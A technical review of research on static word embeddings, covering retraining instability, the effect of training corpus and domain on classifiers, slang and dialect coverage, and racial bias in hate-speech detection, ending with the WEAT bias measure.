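For a classifier, unstable neighbours matter only if they change its answers. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured this directly. Engineers at three companies had told them that retraining a model on slightly newer data often changed its predictions, and that this was one of their biggest problems. To measure prediction disagreement, the researchers trained one classifier on each of two vector sets and compared the answers:

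$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{\left|\{\,z : a(z)\neq b(z)\,\}\right|}{N}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two classifiers, *z* is a test item outside both training sets, and *N* is the number of test items. The top line counts the items on which the two classifiers give different answers. The general definition also allows other measures of the difference between two answers.

The study trained vectors on two copies of English Wikipedia, collected about a year apart in 2017 and 2018, each with about 4.5 billion tokens. It used three methods: GloVe, a variant of word2vec, and matrix completion, which fits dot products of word vectors to a PPMI table. Every experiment was repeated with three random seeds, and the vectors stayed frozen while the classifiers were trained. The sentiment classifier was a linear model on the average of a sentence's word vectors. The named-entity recognition classifier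 was a recurrent neural network, and its results counted only words that were actually part of names.

They found that adding 1% more data to the corpus could change 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task. The change was smaller with uncompressed vectors of 400 numbers, where classifiers using the year-old and newer Wikipedia vectors disagreed on 1.5% to 11.2% of test sentences. The table compares this with the disagreement caused by two changes to the classifier that leave the vectors alone. The columns are four standard collections of labelled sentences, and each cell gives the disagreement for word2vec vectors first and matrix completion vectors second.

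| What changed | SST-2 | MR | Subj | MPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's random starting weights | 3.5% / 7.1% | 2.4% / 9.3% | 1.1% / 4.5% | 1.5% / 4.3% |
| Order of the labelled examples | 9.0% / 6.0% | 5.9% / 10.1% | 0.6% / 6.1% | 5.6% / 1.9% |
| Vectors trained on the newer Wikipedia | 6.6% / 8.7% | 4.0% / 11.2% | 1.5% / 3.4% | 3.3% / 4.8% |

In four of the eight comparisons, shuffling the labelled examples changed more predictions than a year of edits to Wikipedia did. So if swapping one vector set for another changes 6% of the SST-2 predictions, the cause could easily be retraining the classifier rather than the new vectors.

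Leszczynski and colleagues always compared a 2017 set of vectors with a 2018 set trained with the same seed, so they didn't measure how many predictions change when only the vectors' seed changes.

### Vector size, rounding and fine-tuning

Disagreement fell as the vectors took up more memory. Leszczynski and colleagues varied the length from 25 to 800 numbers and rounded each number to between 1 and 32 bits. They also rotated each 2018 set to match its 2017 counterpart before rounding, because early tests showed that this lowered disagreement. Rotation can affect the result because each number is rounded separately, although it would make no difference to an ideal linear classifier.

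Their rule of thumb is that disagreement is about *C* − 1.3 log<sub>2</sub> *M* percentage points, where *M* is the number of bits per word and *C* depends on the task. Doubling *M* therefore cuts disagreement by about 1.3 points. This is a relative reduction of 5% in their least stable case, from 25.9% to 24.6%, and 37% in their most stable one, from 3.5% to 2.2%.

They fitted this rule only to vectors below 1,000 bits per word, because disagreement levelled off above that. At the usual 32 bits per number, a vector of 50 numbers takes 1,600 bits. The rule's range therefore excludes all of Stanford's released sets except the 25-number Twitter set, which takes 800 bits per word. Moving from 100 to 200 numbers should reduce disagreement less than the rule suggests.

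Fine-tuning the vectors also lowered disagreement, in some cases by a lot. Wendlandt and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a network to label words by part of speech. Training moved the vectors of unstable words further than those of stable ones, and seemed to make up for some of the instability. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy to 95.5%, from 85.0% with frozen vectors.

### Disagreement is not error

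Disagreement measures how often two classifiers give different answers, regardless of which is right. On a task with two possible answers, exactly one classifier is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 150 of 1,000 sentences and each is right on 75 of those, their accuracy is identical even though 15% of the answers differ. If one is right on all 150, its accuracy is 15 percentage points higher.

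Leszczynski and colleagues also found that less stable vectors clearly gave worse results in named-entity recognition, but disagreement and quality were not strongly related for many of the sentiment tasks.

Low disagreement doesn't prove quality either. Wikipedia copies from consecutive years lack mostly the same slang, and *solo* has mostly English neighbours in the embeddings from each. Classifiers that use these embeddings can agree on nearly every tweet and still misclassify the same ones. So we can treat their disagreement as a measure of noise, but we can't use it to estimate how much would change if we replaced Wikipedia with Twitter.

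### Predicting disagreement from the vectors

Measuring disagreement by training many classifiers takes time, so Leszczynski and colleagues looked for a way to estimate it from the vectors alone. Their eigenspace instability measure relies on the fact that a linear regression can produce only patterns of scores that are weighted sums of its input columns. If two vector sets allow the same patterns, regressions trained on them with the same labels will make the same predictions, even if the vectors themselves differ.

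For example, suppose a vocabulary has only two words, *great* and *awful*, and each vector is a single number. If one set of vectors gives them 1 and −1, a regression without a constant term can only give the two words opposite scores. If a second set gives both words 1, the regression can only give them equal scores. The measure between these two sets is 1, its value for sets that share no pattern of scores and together cover every possible pattern. A third set with 2 and −2 allows exactly the same patterns as the first, so the measure between those two is 0.

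Leszczynski and colleagues describe the measure in their abstract as a bound on disagreement, but they prove an exact equality for a different quantity. For linear regression with random labels, the measure equals the expected squared difference between the two models' predictions on their training points, relative to the size of the labels. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that choose between categories, so how useful the measure is for them has to be tested empirically.

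To answer it, they compared pairs of 2017 and 2018 sets of many sizes and levels of rounding, and checked which measures ranked the pairs in the same order as the actual disagreement. A simple alternative was the overlap between a word's five nearest neighbours in the two sets, averaged over 1,000 common words. They also included the cosine distance after mapping one set onto the other. These are the rank correlations for GloVe vectors:

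| Measure | SST-2 | Subj | Named-entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenspace instability | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Distance after mapping | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Neighbour overlap did about as well as the new eigenspace measure, and often slightly better, though no proof supports it. Across these three tasks and all three training methods, using neighbour overlap to pick the more stable of two pairs gave the wrong answer 11–23% of the time, compared with 15–24% for the eigenspace measure. Short neighbour lists worked best, and lists of 1,000 were the worst of the lengths tested. Gonen and colleagues found that long lists were steadier for detecting changes in usage, so the best length seems to depend on the purpose.

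In this test, the pairs differed from each other mainly in vector size and rounding. Neighbour overlap evidently indicates which of these choices makes a classifier less stable. The test does not show whether it also indicates how many predictions will change between a Wikipedia set and a Twitter set, because those sets also differ in missing words and word senses.

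## Experiments that train the same classifier on vectors from different corpora

To see how much the corpus matters to a classifier, researchers train the same classifier separately on vectors from each of two corpora and compare the scores on the same test items. Nearly all of them report accuracy or F1, not how often the two classifiers' predictions differ. The corpora always differ in something besides the kind of text, usually size or vocabulary.

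### Film reviews against Wikipedia and news

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *How to Generate a Good Word Embedding?*, controlled more variables than most studies. They trained CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, on nine corpora, each made up of Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, a mixture of the two, or IMDB film reviews. They used the same vocabulary for every corpus, the 200,000 most frequent words in both Wikipedia and the *Times*. The IMDB corpus had only 13 million tokens, while the largest mixture had 2.8 billion.

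They tested the vectors on eight tasks. Four measure the vectors directly, for example by asking which of four words is a synonym of a given word. The other four use the vectors in a larger system:

- **Review sentiment:** logistic regression on the frequency-weighted average of a film review's word vectors, which stay frozen.
- **Sentence sentiment:** Kim's network on single sentences from film reviews, with fine-tuned vectors and five runs averaged.
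- **Named-entity recognition:** the vectors as extra input to an already strong system.
- **Part-of-speech tagging:** a neural network that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, with fine-tuned vectors.

Scores on these tasks aren't comparable, because almost any tagger gets more than 95% of words right while review accuracy varies much more. Lai and colleagues therefore defined a performance gain ratio:

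$$\mathrm{PGR}(a) = \frac{p_a - p_{\text{rand}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{rand}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the score with vector set *a*, *p*<sub>rand</sub> is the score with random vectors of the same length, and *p*<sub>best</sub> is the score with the best set in the comparison. The best set gets 100, a set no better than random numbers gets 0, and a set that does worse than random numbers gets a negative ratio. These are the ratios for five of the corpora:

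| Corpus | Review sentiment | Sentence sentiment | Named entities | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 1.2 billion tokens | 50 | 85 | 76 | 96 |
| Wikipedia, 1.6 billion | 51 | 86 | 100 | 94 |
| Both, 2.8 billion | 50 | 91 | 97 | 100 |
| Both, 10 million | 42 | 77 | 49 | 42 |
| Film reviews, 13 million | 100 | 100 | 26 | −13 |

The ratios hide how large the differences are in ordinary terms. On review sentiment, random vectors gave an accuracy of 64.4% and CBOW vectors from the 2.8-billion-token corpus gave 74.7%. If that gain is half the best one, the film-review vectors reached about 85%, a lead of some 10 points. The same conversion gives them a lead of only 0.7 points on sentence sentiment. They trail by about 3 points of F1 on named entities and 1.4 points on part-of-speech tagging, where the entire gap between random vectors and the best ones is about 1.2 points.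 (The conversion assumes that the ratios and the raw scores come from the same runs.)

The vocabulary was fixed, so the film-review set's lead must come from more useful vectors for the same words, not from covering film jargon that the other sets lacked. Lai and colleagues give the example of *season*, whose neighbours include *episode* and *installment* in the film-review set, and *homestand* and *playoffs* in the Wikipedia and news set. The word's sense clearly shifts, but it's hard to see how that would help tell a good review from a bad one, so the example doesn't explain the gain.

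The lead is much smaller on sentence sentiment. Fine-tuning probably accounts for some of this, since the network could adjust the Wikipedia and news vectors to the task. The training corpus also matched this task less closely, because the sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes, although Lai and colleagues describe both sentiment tasks as using IMDB text. The result on named entities is probably poor because film reviews rarely mention the people and places in newswire.

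Adding more text of the same kind helped more on named entities than on review sentiment. On named entities, vectors trained on the mixture of Wikipedia and news scored 49 with 10 million tokens, 85 with 100 million and 98 with a billion. On review sentiment, their score rose from 42 to 51 and then stopped improving, so the extra text did not close the gap.

Lai and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of text. Adding 13 million tokens of Wikipedia and news to all 13 million tokens of film reviews lowered the review-sentiment ratio from 100 to 88, or roughly 2.5 points of accuracy. With only a fifth of the reviews, about 2.6 million tokens, the ratio was 91, and adding the same outside text lowered it to 64. Lai and colleagues concluded that a corpus's domain matters more than its size and that a pure corpus beats a mixed one.

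That conclusion holds for review sentiment, but the rest of the table shows that "the right domain" depends on the task as well as the text. On some tests of word meaning, vectors from Wikipedia also beat those from the *Times*, even though the Wikipedia corpus was a fraction of the size. In *Corpora Compared*, Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2020) didn't train a classifier, but they found something similar on Swedish analogy questions, where vectors from a 767-million-token Wikipedia mostly beat those from a 1.08-billion-token general corpus.

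### Spanish Wikipedia against Spanish tweets

In *Using Word Embeddings in Twitter Election Classification*, Yang, Macdonald and Ounis (2016) compared word2vec vectors trained on over a million Spanish Wikipedia articles with vectors trained on over 20 million Spanish tweets from the first half of 2015. They used the vectors to classify Spanish tweets by whether they were about Venezuela's 2015 parliamentary election. They had 5,747 labelled tweets, and the labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 52%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement). The researchers cleaned both corpora in the same way and gave words without a vector a random one.

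The Wikipedia vectors covered 51% of the distinct words in the labelled tweets and the Twitter vectors covered 66%. The scores barely moved.

| Classifier | Vectors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on averaged vectors | Wikipedia | 74.9 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| Support vector machine on averaged vectors | Twitter | 74.3 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Convolutional network | Wikipedia | 81.6 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
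| Convolutional network | Twitter | 80.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

(A support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.) After the switch to Twitter vectors, the network finds about 34 more of the 2,274 election tweets, but it also produces about 25 more false alarms.

The 15 points of extra coverage probably did so little because the added words tend to be rare, and a word that occurs in one or two tweets can change the classifier's answer on at most one or two tweets. Of the 1,527 distinct words that only the Twitter set covered, 818 were user names, 335 were hashtags, and most of the other 374 were misspellings and stretched words such as *urgenteeeee*. Only 26 words were in the Wikipedia set but not the Twitter set. Yang and colleagues don't report coverage over running text, which would probably have differed by much less than 15 points.

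Changing the context window and vector length affected F1 more than switching between Wikipedia and Twitter did. When Yang and colleagues varied these two settings on the Twitter corpus alone, F1 ranged from 70.3 to 72.6 for the support vector machine and from 75.9 to 77.1 for the network. A support vector machine that used weighted word counts instead of vectors scored 74.8, higher than the same classifier with either the Wikipedia or the Twitter vectors.

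Yang and colleagues conclude that the corpus should match the text to be classified, but their evidence is weak. Their significance test (p = 0.0042) compared the network with the word-count classifier. They didn't test the difference between the two corpora, which was only half a point of F1 and could be noise from retraining.

Low coverage can hurt a classifier whose pretrained vectors are frozen. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) reports a collection of tweets in which almost half of the vocabulary was missing from Google's news vectors. On these tweets, a network that started from random vectors did much better than one with frozen pretrained vectors, where the missing words kept their initial random vectors throughout training.

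### Sentiment in English tweets

Wang and Li (2020), in *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*, tested two of Stanford's GloVe sets, both with 200 numbers per word, and two word2vec sets. They used the same simple convolutional network throughout. In one test it labelled about 25,000 tweets as positive or negative, and in another it sorted 1,101 sentences from film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive.

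| Vectors | Numbers per word | Accuracy on tweets | Accuracy on film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 200 | 84.1% | not tested |
| GloVe, Twitter | 200 | 86.9% | not tested |
| word2vec, Google News | 300 | 86.8% | 43.8% |
| word2vec, Twitter | 400 | 90.4% | 40.0% |

The Twitter vectors did better on tweets with both methods and worse on film reviews, as we would expect if the kind of text matters. The GloVe comparison is particularly useful because the method and vector length are the same and the gap is 2.8 points, or about 700 tweets. The gap on film reviews is only 42 sentences.

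Another result in the same study makes these gaps less convincing. Wang and Li centred and rescaled the vectors, then split each set into a part that it shares with the other set and a part of its own. When they trained the network on the two parts of the word2vec Twitter set side by side, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.4%, even though the parts contain almost the same information as the original vectors. This changed the score by more than switching from Google News to Twitter did, so the network was probably sensitive to the scale of its input. Wang and Li don't report repeated runs.

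Barreto, Moura and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment analysis in tweets*, ran a much larger comparison of 14 word representations, using 22 collections of labelled tweets and five kinds of classifier. They averaged the frozen vectors of each tweet's words and scored every combination by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data after training on the rest. Two of the representations were Stanford's Wikipedia and newswire vectors, with 300 numbers per word, and its Twitter vectors, with 200.

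With a support vector machine, the Twitter set was more accurate on 14 of the 22 collections. It was more accurate on 12 of the 13 collections with more than 1,000 tweets, by between 0.2 and 2.1 points and by 1.4 on average. The exception was a collection of tweets about a presidential debate, on which the Wikipedia and newswire set was more accurate by 4.8 points. The Wikipedia and newswire set was also more accurate on seven of the nine smaller collections, but some of these are so small that a few tweets can change the result. In the smallest, which has 65 tweets, one tweet changes accuracy by 1.5 points.

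The ranking didn't depend on using the support vector machine. The table gives each set's accuracy rank among the 14 representations, where 1 is best. Random forests and XGBoost are classifiers that combine many decision trees.

| Classifier | GloVe Twitter | GloVe Wikipedia and newswire |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 | 7 |
| Support vector machine | 12 | 13 |
| Small neural network | 7 | 11 |
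| Random forest | 3 | 11 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 10 |

The Twitter set ranked higher every time, despite its shorter vectors. But the method or corpus size can easily matter more than whether the text came from Twitter. Over all combinations, the best representation came from 1.9 million tweets and a method that also used sentiment labels, while another set from 1.28 million tweets came second to last. Google's news vectors ranked just above Stanford's Twitter set.

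*TF-CR* (Zubiaga, 2020) tested the same word vectors on 16 collections of tweets and other text, using logistic regression on averaged vectors. Word2vec vectors trained on tweets beat Google's news vectors on all five tweet collections, with F1 gains that ranged from 0.6 points on hate speech to 4.1 on one sentiment collection and averaged 1.9. The Twitter vectors also won on all six collections of reviews of books, hotels and other things, by an average of 1.2 points, which suggests that the gain did not come only from matching tweets with tweets. Reviews are informal too, which may explain part of this, but the Twitter vectors were probably also longer (400 dimensions against 300).

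The ranking of Stanford's two sets reversed on product reviews, where the Wikipedia and newswire vectors did better than the Twitter vectors. In *Lifelong Domain Word Embedding via Meta-Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on frozen vectors to identify the type of product an Amazon review was about, and averaged ten runs. The Wikipedia and newswire vectors scored 70.1% on computer components, 72.5% on kitchen storage and 82.3% on cat supplies, compared with 69.6%, 70.7% and 80.0% for the Twitter vectors. This gives some support to the guess by Boggust and colleagues that Wikipedia vectors suit customer reviews better, although the Wikipedia set again had 300 numbers per word and the Twitter set 200.

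### Names in newswire and on social media

Stanford's newer vectors give the most recent comparison. Carlson and colleagues trained the same named-entity system on frozen vectors from the 2014 Wikipedia and newswire set, its 2024 successor, and the Dolma set, whose corpus includes a large amount of Reddit. They tested it on four collections: newswire from the 2003 competition, a modernised version of that test, news from 2023 published outside the United States, and posts from sites such as YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. These are the F1 scores for whole names, with 300 numbers per word:

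| Test text | 2014 Wikipedia and newswire | 2024 Wikipedia and newswire | 2024 Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire, 2003 competition | 90.60 | 90.72 | 90.05 |
| Modernised version of that test | 84.25 | 84.06 | 85.14 |
| News from outside the US, 2023 | 84.53 | 84.89 | 86.23 |
| Social media | 36.64 | 37.17 | 39.44 |

The Dolma set scored 2.8 points higher than the 2014 set on social media and about half a point lower on the old newswire. This fits the idea that vectors trained on a corpus containing Reddit work better on Reddit-like text. Carlson and colleagues also give an example of newer vectors helping with slang. In the sentence "Man Finna bring me a ❤ up to my job", the system labelled *Finna* (a form of "going to") as a person when it used the 2014 set, but correctly left the word unlabelled when it used the 2024 Wikipedia and newswire set.

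But the Dolma set differs from the 2014 set in more than its share of Reddit text, because its corpus is much larger and newer and its vocabulary is three times the size. It also gained 1.7 points on the 2023 news, which is edited text, so recency or size must account for some of its advantage. Its training corpus may overlap with the test set, since it includes all of Dolma's Reddit text and some of the test posts came from Reddit.

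When Carlson and colleagues counted individual words instead of whole names, the social-media scores were 33.73, 33.33 and 34.22, and the gain for Dolma shrank to half a point. Changing the vector length also affected the scores about as much as changing the corpus did. With the 2014 set, the whole-name score on social media was 32.95 at 50 dimensions, 36.48 at 100, 35.68 at 200 and 36.64 at 300.

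### Matching the domain or mixing corpora

Lai and colleagues advise against adding outside text, but Li and colleagues found that it helped. They used a support vector machine to sort 25,964 tweets into 11 topics, such as sports, politics and business, with vectors from tweets, from general text (news, Wikipedia and web pages), or from both. The combined set did best, followed by the two tweet-only sets, then general text, and Google's news vectors came last.

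Google's vectors had a disadvantage largely unrelated to their training on news. They keep capital letters, but Li and colleagues lowercased their tweets, so a lowercased name might match the wrong entry or none. Li and colleagues also blame junk entries that Google never removed.

Differences in proportion can't explain the disagreement about mixing. Tweets made up about 30% of the words in Li and colleagues' combined corpus. Lai and colleagues tried a corpus with a similar share of film reviews, one-third, and it scored only 68. Three other differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

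**Vocabulary.** Lai and colleagues fixed their vocabulary at 200,000 words, so outside text could only change the vectors of words already in it. Li and colleagues let the vocabulary grow to 3.7 million words and phrases in the combined set, compared with 2.9 million in the matching tweet set, even though they raised the minimum number of occurrences from 10 to 15. Many of the additions are presumably names of people, companies and places, which are good clues to a tweet's topic.

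News and Wikipedia discuss sport, politics and business in much the same terms as tweets do, so vectors trained on them are useful to a topic classifier. They contain far fewer opinions about films. Outside text was therefore more useful for the topic task than for the review task.

**The amount of matching text.** Li and colleagues had nearly 200 million tweets (2.8 billion words) and found that performance changed little beyond 100 million. More tweets would therefore have added little, while another kind of text could still help. This doesn't explain why Lai and colleagues found that outside text did the most harm when they had the fewest reviews, because we would expect outside text to help more when the corpus is small.

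Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which of them matters most. Li and colleagues also don't report repeated runs, and they compared the combined set on only one task.

Results on product reviews fall between the two positions. For each of three product tasks, Xu and colleagues trained word2vec on 30 megabytes of reviews from the same product category, probably five or six million words. These vectors beat Stanford's 6-billion-token Wikipedia and newswire vectors by 4 to 9 points on all three tasks, and beat the 840-billion-token web vectors on two. Adding reviews from 200 other product categories left accuracy about the same on two tasks and lowered it by 1.1 points on cat supplies.

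Adding selected text did help. Xu and colleagues give the example of *Java*, which in a general corpus also means coffee and an island. They trained a small network to predict whether a word has similar neighbours in two product categories, and borrowed the word's contexts from another category only if the network predicted that it did. This roughly doubled the training material and raised accuracy from 79.4%, 76.6% and 87.0% with the matching reviews alone to 80.9%, 77.5% and 88.3%. The result fits the explanation that mixing hurts because it gives one vector to two different uses of a word, since selecting contexts this way should then remove much of the harm.

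Another solution is to keep the corpora separate and join the vectors, so that each word has its general-text vector followed by its matching-text vector. The classifier can then learn which part to rely on. Xu and colleagues joined the web vectors to the ones from 30 megabytes of matching reviews and got 81.1%, 78.0% and 88.5%, better than either set alone on every task. Wang and Li also raised their accuracy on tweets, to 93.5% for GloVe and 95.7% for word2vec, by joining a Twitter set and a general set. But joining their two Twitter sets gave 96.2%, so the gain needn't come from mixing two kinds of text. Joined vectors are also longer, which could itself help, and neither study tested whether joining two general sets would have done as well.

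Zubiaga trained vectors on each of the 16 collections and compared them with four pretrained sets. The in-domain vectors beat all four sets on every English collection with more than 4 million texts, and lost to at least one of them on every smaller English collection. On a collection of about 20,000 newsgroup posts, the in-domain vectors had an F1 of 60.7, compared with 74.8 for Stanford's Wikipedia vectors. On 25 million tweets sorted by topic, they had an F1 of 37.6, compared with 29.6 for the Wikipedia vectors. These scores may overstate how well in-domain vectors would work on future messages, because Zubiaga trained them on the entire collection, including the test texts (without their labels), which someone building such a classifier wouldn't have.

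The threshold can't be a general rule, since Lai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did well with far less text. It probably depends on the length of the texts, the training settings and how unusual the language of the task is. Still, in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Existing Word Embedding Approaches* (2023), which used a recurrent network on tweets, vectors trained on the task's own text also did better only on the larger dataset. On 100,000 tweets labelled as spam or normal, GloVe vectors trained on those tweets had an F1 of 84.8, against 81.8 for ready-made vectors. On 5,000 tweets labelled as abusive or hateful, the ready-made vectors did better, with 78.2 against 76.7.

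On the spam task, the contextual model BERT had an F1 of 97.9, far above any of the static vectors. Much of that lead disappeared when the researchers cleaned the tweets further, by removing common words, symbols and user names and reducing words to their dictionary forms. BERT's score fell to 82.2 and the static vectors' to about 79.

### The results side by side

Gains are in points of accuracy or F1, and a minus sign means that the second corpus did worse.

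| Study | Task | Change of corpus | Gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Film-review sentiment | Wikipedia and news to film reviews | about +10 (estimated) | Corpus 200 times smaller |
| Lai and colleagues | Part-of-speech tagging | Wikipedia and news to film reviews | about −1.4 (estimated) | Corpus 200 times smaller |
| Yang and colleagues | Election tweets in Spanish | Wikipedia to tweets | +0.5 (network), +0.8 (support vector machine) | Vocabulary and corpus size |
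| Wang and Li | Tweet sentiment | GloVe Wikipedia and newswire to GloVe Twitter | +2.8 | Vocabulary and corpus size |
| Wang and Li | Film-review sentences | Google News to tweets | −3.8 | Vector length, 300 to 400; only 1,101 test sentences |
| Barreto and colleagues | Tweet sentiment, 13 larger collections | GloVe Wikipedia and newswire to GloVe Twitter | +0.2 to +2.1 on 12, −4.8 on one | Vector length, 300 to 200; vocabulary |
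| Zubiaga | Five tweet tasks | Google News to tweets | +0.6 to +4.1 | Probably vector length; gains on reviews too |
| Xu and colleagues | Product type from reviews | GloVe Wikipedia and newswire to GloVe Twitter | −0.5, −1.8, −2.3 | Vector length, 300 to 200; vocabulary |
| Li and colleagues | Tweet topics | Tweets to tweets plus general text | Positive | Vocabulary, cut-off and corpus size |
| Carlson and colleagues | Names in social media | 2014 Wikipedia and newswire to 2024 Dolma | +2.8 | Date, vocabulary and corpus size |
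| Carlson and colleagues | Names in 2003 newswire | 2014 Wikipedia and newswire to 2024 Dolma | −0.6 | Date, vocabulary and corpus size |

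## Tests on slang, dialect and mixed-language text

Yang and colleagues gained less than a point of F1 when they switched from Wikipedia to Twitter vectors, probably because most of the words the Twitter vectors added were rare. Any large effect of the corpus should appear on messages full of slang, dialect or words from two languages. Such messages are a small part of most test sets, so an average score can hide failures on them.

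### Slang

Urban Dictionary is a website where anyone can define a slang term and vote on other people's definitions. In *Urban Dictionary Embeddings for Slang NLP Applications* (2020), Wilson, Magdy and colleagues trained fastText vectors on the whole dictionary. It covered about 2 million terms and contained about 200 million tokens, less than 1% of the size of Stanford's Twitter corpus.

They used each vector set as the starting point for the same classifier, which averages the word vectors and applies logistic regression. In one test, the classifier sorted 12,284 tweets into positive, negative and neutral. In the other, it looked for sarcasm in tweets labelled automatically from hashtags such as *#sarcastic*. They ran both tests without and then with extra features for phrases of up to five words. The table gives the accuracy of each run.

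| Starting vectors | Sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 / 55.3 | 79.0 / 79.4 |
| word2vec, Google News | 57.4 / 58.1 | 77.6 / 80.1 |
| fastText, web pages | 59.6 / 60.4 | 78.8 / 80.2 |
| GloVe, web pages | 63.4 / 63.6 | 79.7 / 80.4 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 63.5 / 65.0 | 79.0 / 81.0 |
| fastText, Urban Dictionary | 64.4 / 63.4 | 80.2 / 81.2 |

The Urban Dictionary vectors came first in three of the four comparisons, but by only 0.2 to 0.9 points, and the Twitter vectors beat them by 1.6 points in the fourth. Wilson and colleagues report one score per setting, so retraining noise could account for gaps this small. It is more impressive that the Urban Dictionary vectors scored about as well as vectors trained on corpora more than a hundred times larger.

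The nearest neighbours differ far more than the scores do. *Nmhbu* ("not much, how 'bout you?") has no entry in the Google News set or in either GloVe set. The fastText web model builds a vector for it from pieces of the word, and its neighbours there are mangled street names such as *StreetBaltimore*. In the Urban Dictionary set, its neighbours are greetings such as *wuzzap*. But the Urban Dictionary set places *giraffe* near *girrhino* and *gipraffe*, while the general sets place it near other animals.

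Wilson and colleagues also ran eight word-similarity tests, which compare the cosine between two words' vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. The Twitter vectors came last on all eight, although they were among the best for classifying tweets. The Google News vectors, which scored higher on all eight, were the worst of the pretrained sets in every classification test. Word-similarity scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing vectors to classify tweets.

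Neither classification test isolates the effect of slang. The sentiment tweets are about named people, gun control, vegetarianism and similar topics, and all tweets count equally whether or not they contain slang. Without separate scores for the tweets that contain slang, we can't tell whether a gain of 0.9 points is a small improvement across all tweets or a large one on a few.

### African American English

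African American English is a dialect spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows how software can misjudge the dialect. Perspective, a public tool for scoring toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

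They then trained a recurrent network, starting from GloVe vectors, on each of two collections of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned from census data which words are typical of areas with different populations. The last column of the table shows how often the classifier applied a label to tweets that human annotators had not given that label.

| Training collection | Dialect of test tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged |
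|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, label "offensive" | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, label "abusive" | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

On the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English tweets than on white-aligned ones, but it wrongly flagged inoffensive African American English tweets about five times as often. This is possible because the annotators had labelled nearly all the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged almost everything in that group would usually be right. With 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the group misclassified and a total error rate of only 5.7%, inoffensive tweets can have made up at most about 12% of the group.

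The problem carried over to a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where the classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Among tweets from people who had reported their own race, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive. Sap and colleagues had no human labels for these tweets and assumed that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

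The classifiers started from pretrained vectors, which may have contributed to the bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, show that the bias can arise without them. They trained logistic regression on weighted counts of words and short phrases, leaving out pretrained vectors to avoid importing bias from them. They trained on five labelled collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then compared predictions on 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote in African American English with predictions on 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on the first of the shared collections labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second's. One trained on the other labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. Some of the gap may reflect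 real differences in how often people use certain words, but in most cases it shrank but remained when Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword.

The labels are a better explanation. In both collections that Sap and colleagues used, the more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). To test whether extra information would change people's judgments, Sap and colleagues asked them to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings each. Without extra information, raters judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

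Later work supports this. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate text in the dialect as more toxic, and that the annotators' own race had no effect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty for relying on signs of the dialect, which substantially reduced the false alarms and hardly affected hate-speech detection overall.

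These experiments show that biased labels are enough to produce the problem, but they don't rule out that pretrained vectors contribute too. None of them replaced Wikipedia vectors with Twitter vectors and recounted the false alarms.

### Whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in the classifier

Researchers often look for bias in the vectors themselves, using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two lists of target words, *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub>, such as mostly male and mostly female occupations, and two lists of attribute words, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, such as male and female pronouns. For each target word *t* it calculates how much closer the word is to the first attribute list than to the second:

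$$s(t) = \operatorname*{mean}_{m\in A_1}\,\cos(t,m) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{f\in A_2}\,\cos(t,f)$$

The WEAT score is the average of *s* over *T*<sub>1</sub> minus its average over *T*<sub>2</sub>, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over both lists. With these lists, a score of 0 means that both kinds of occupation have the same average lean towards male or female words.

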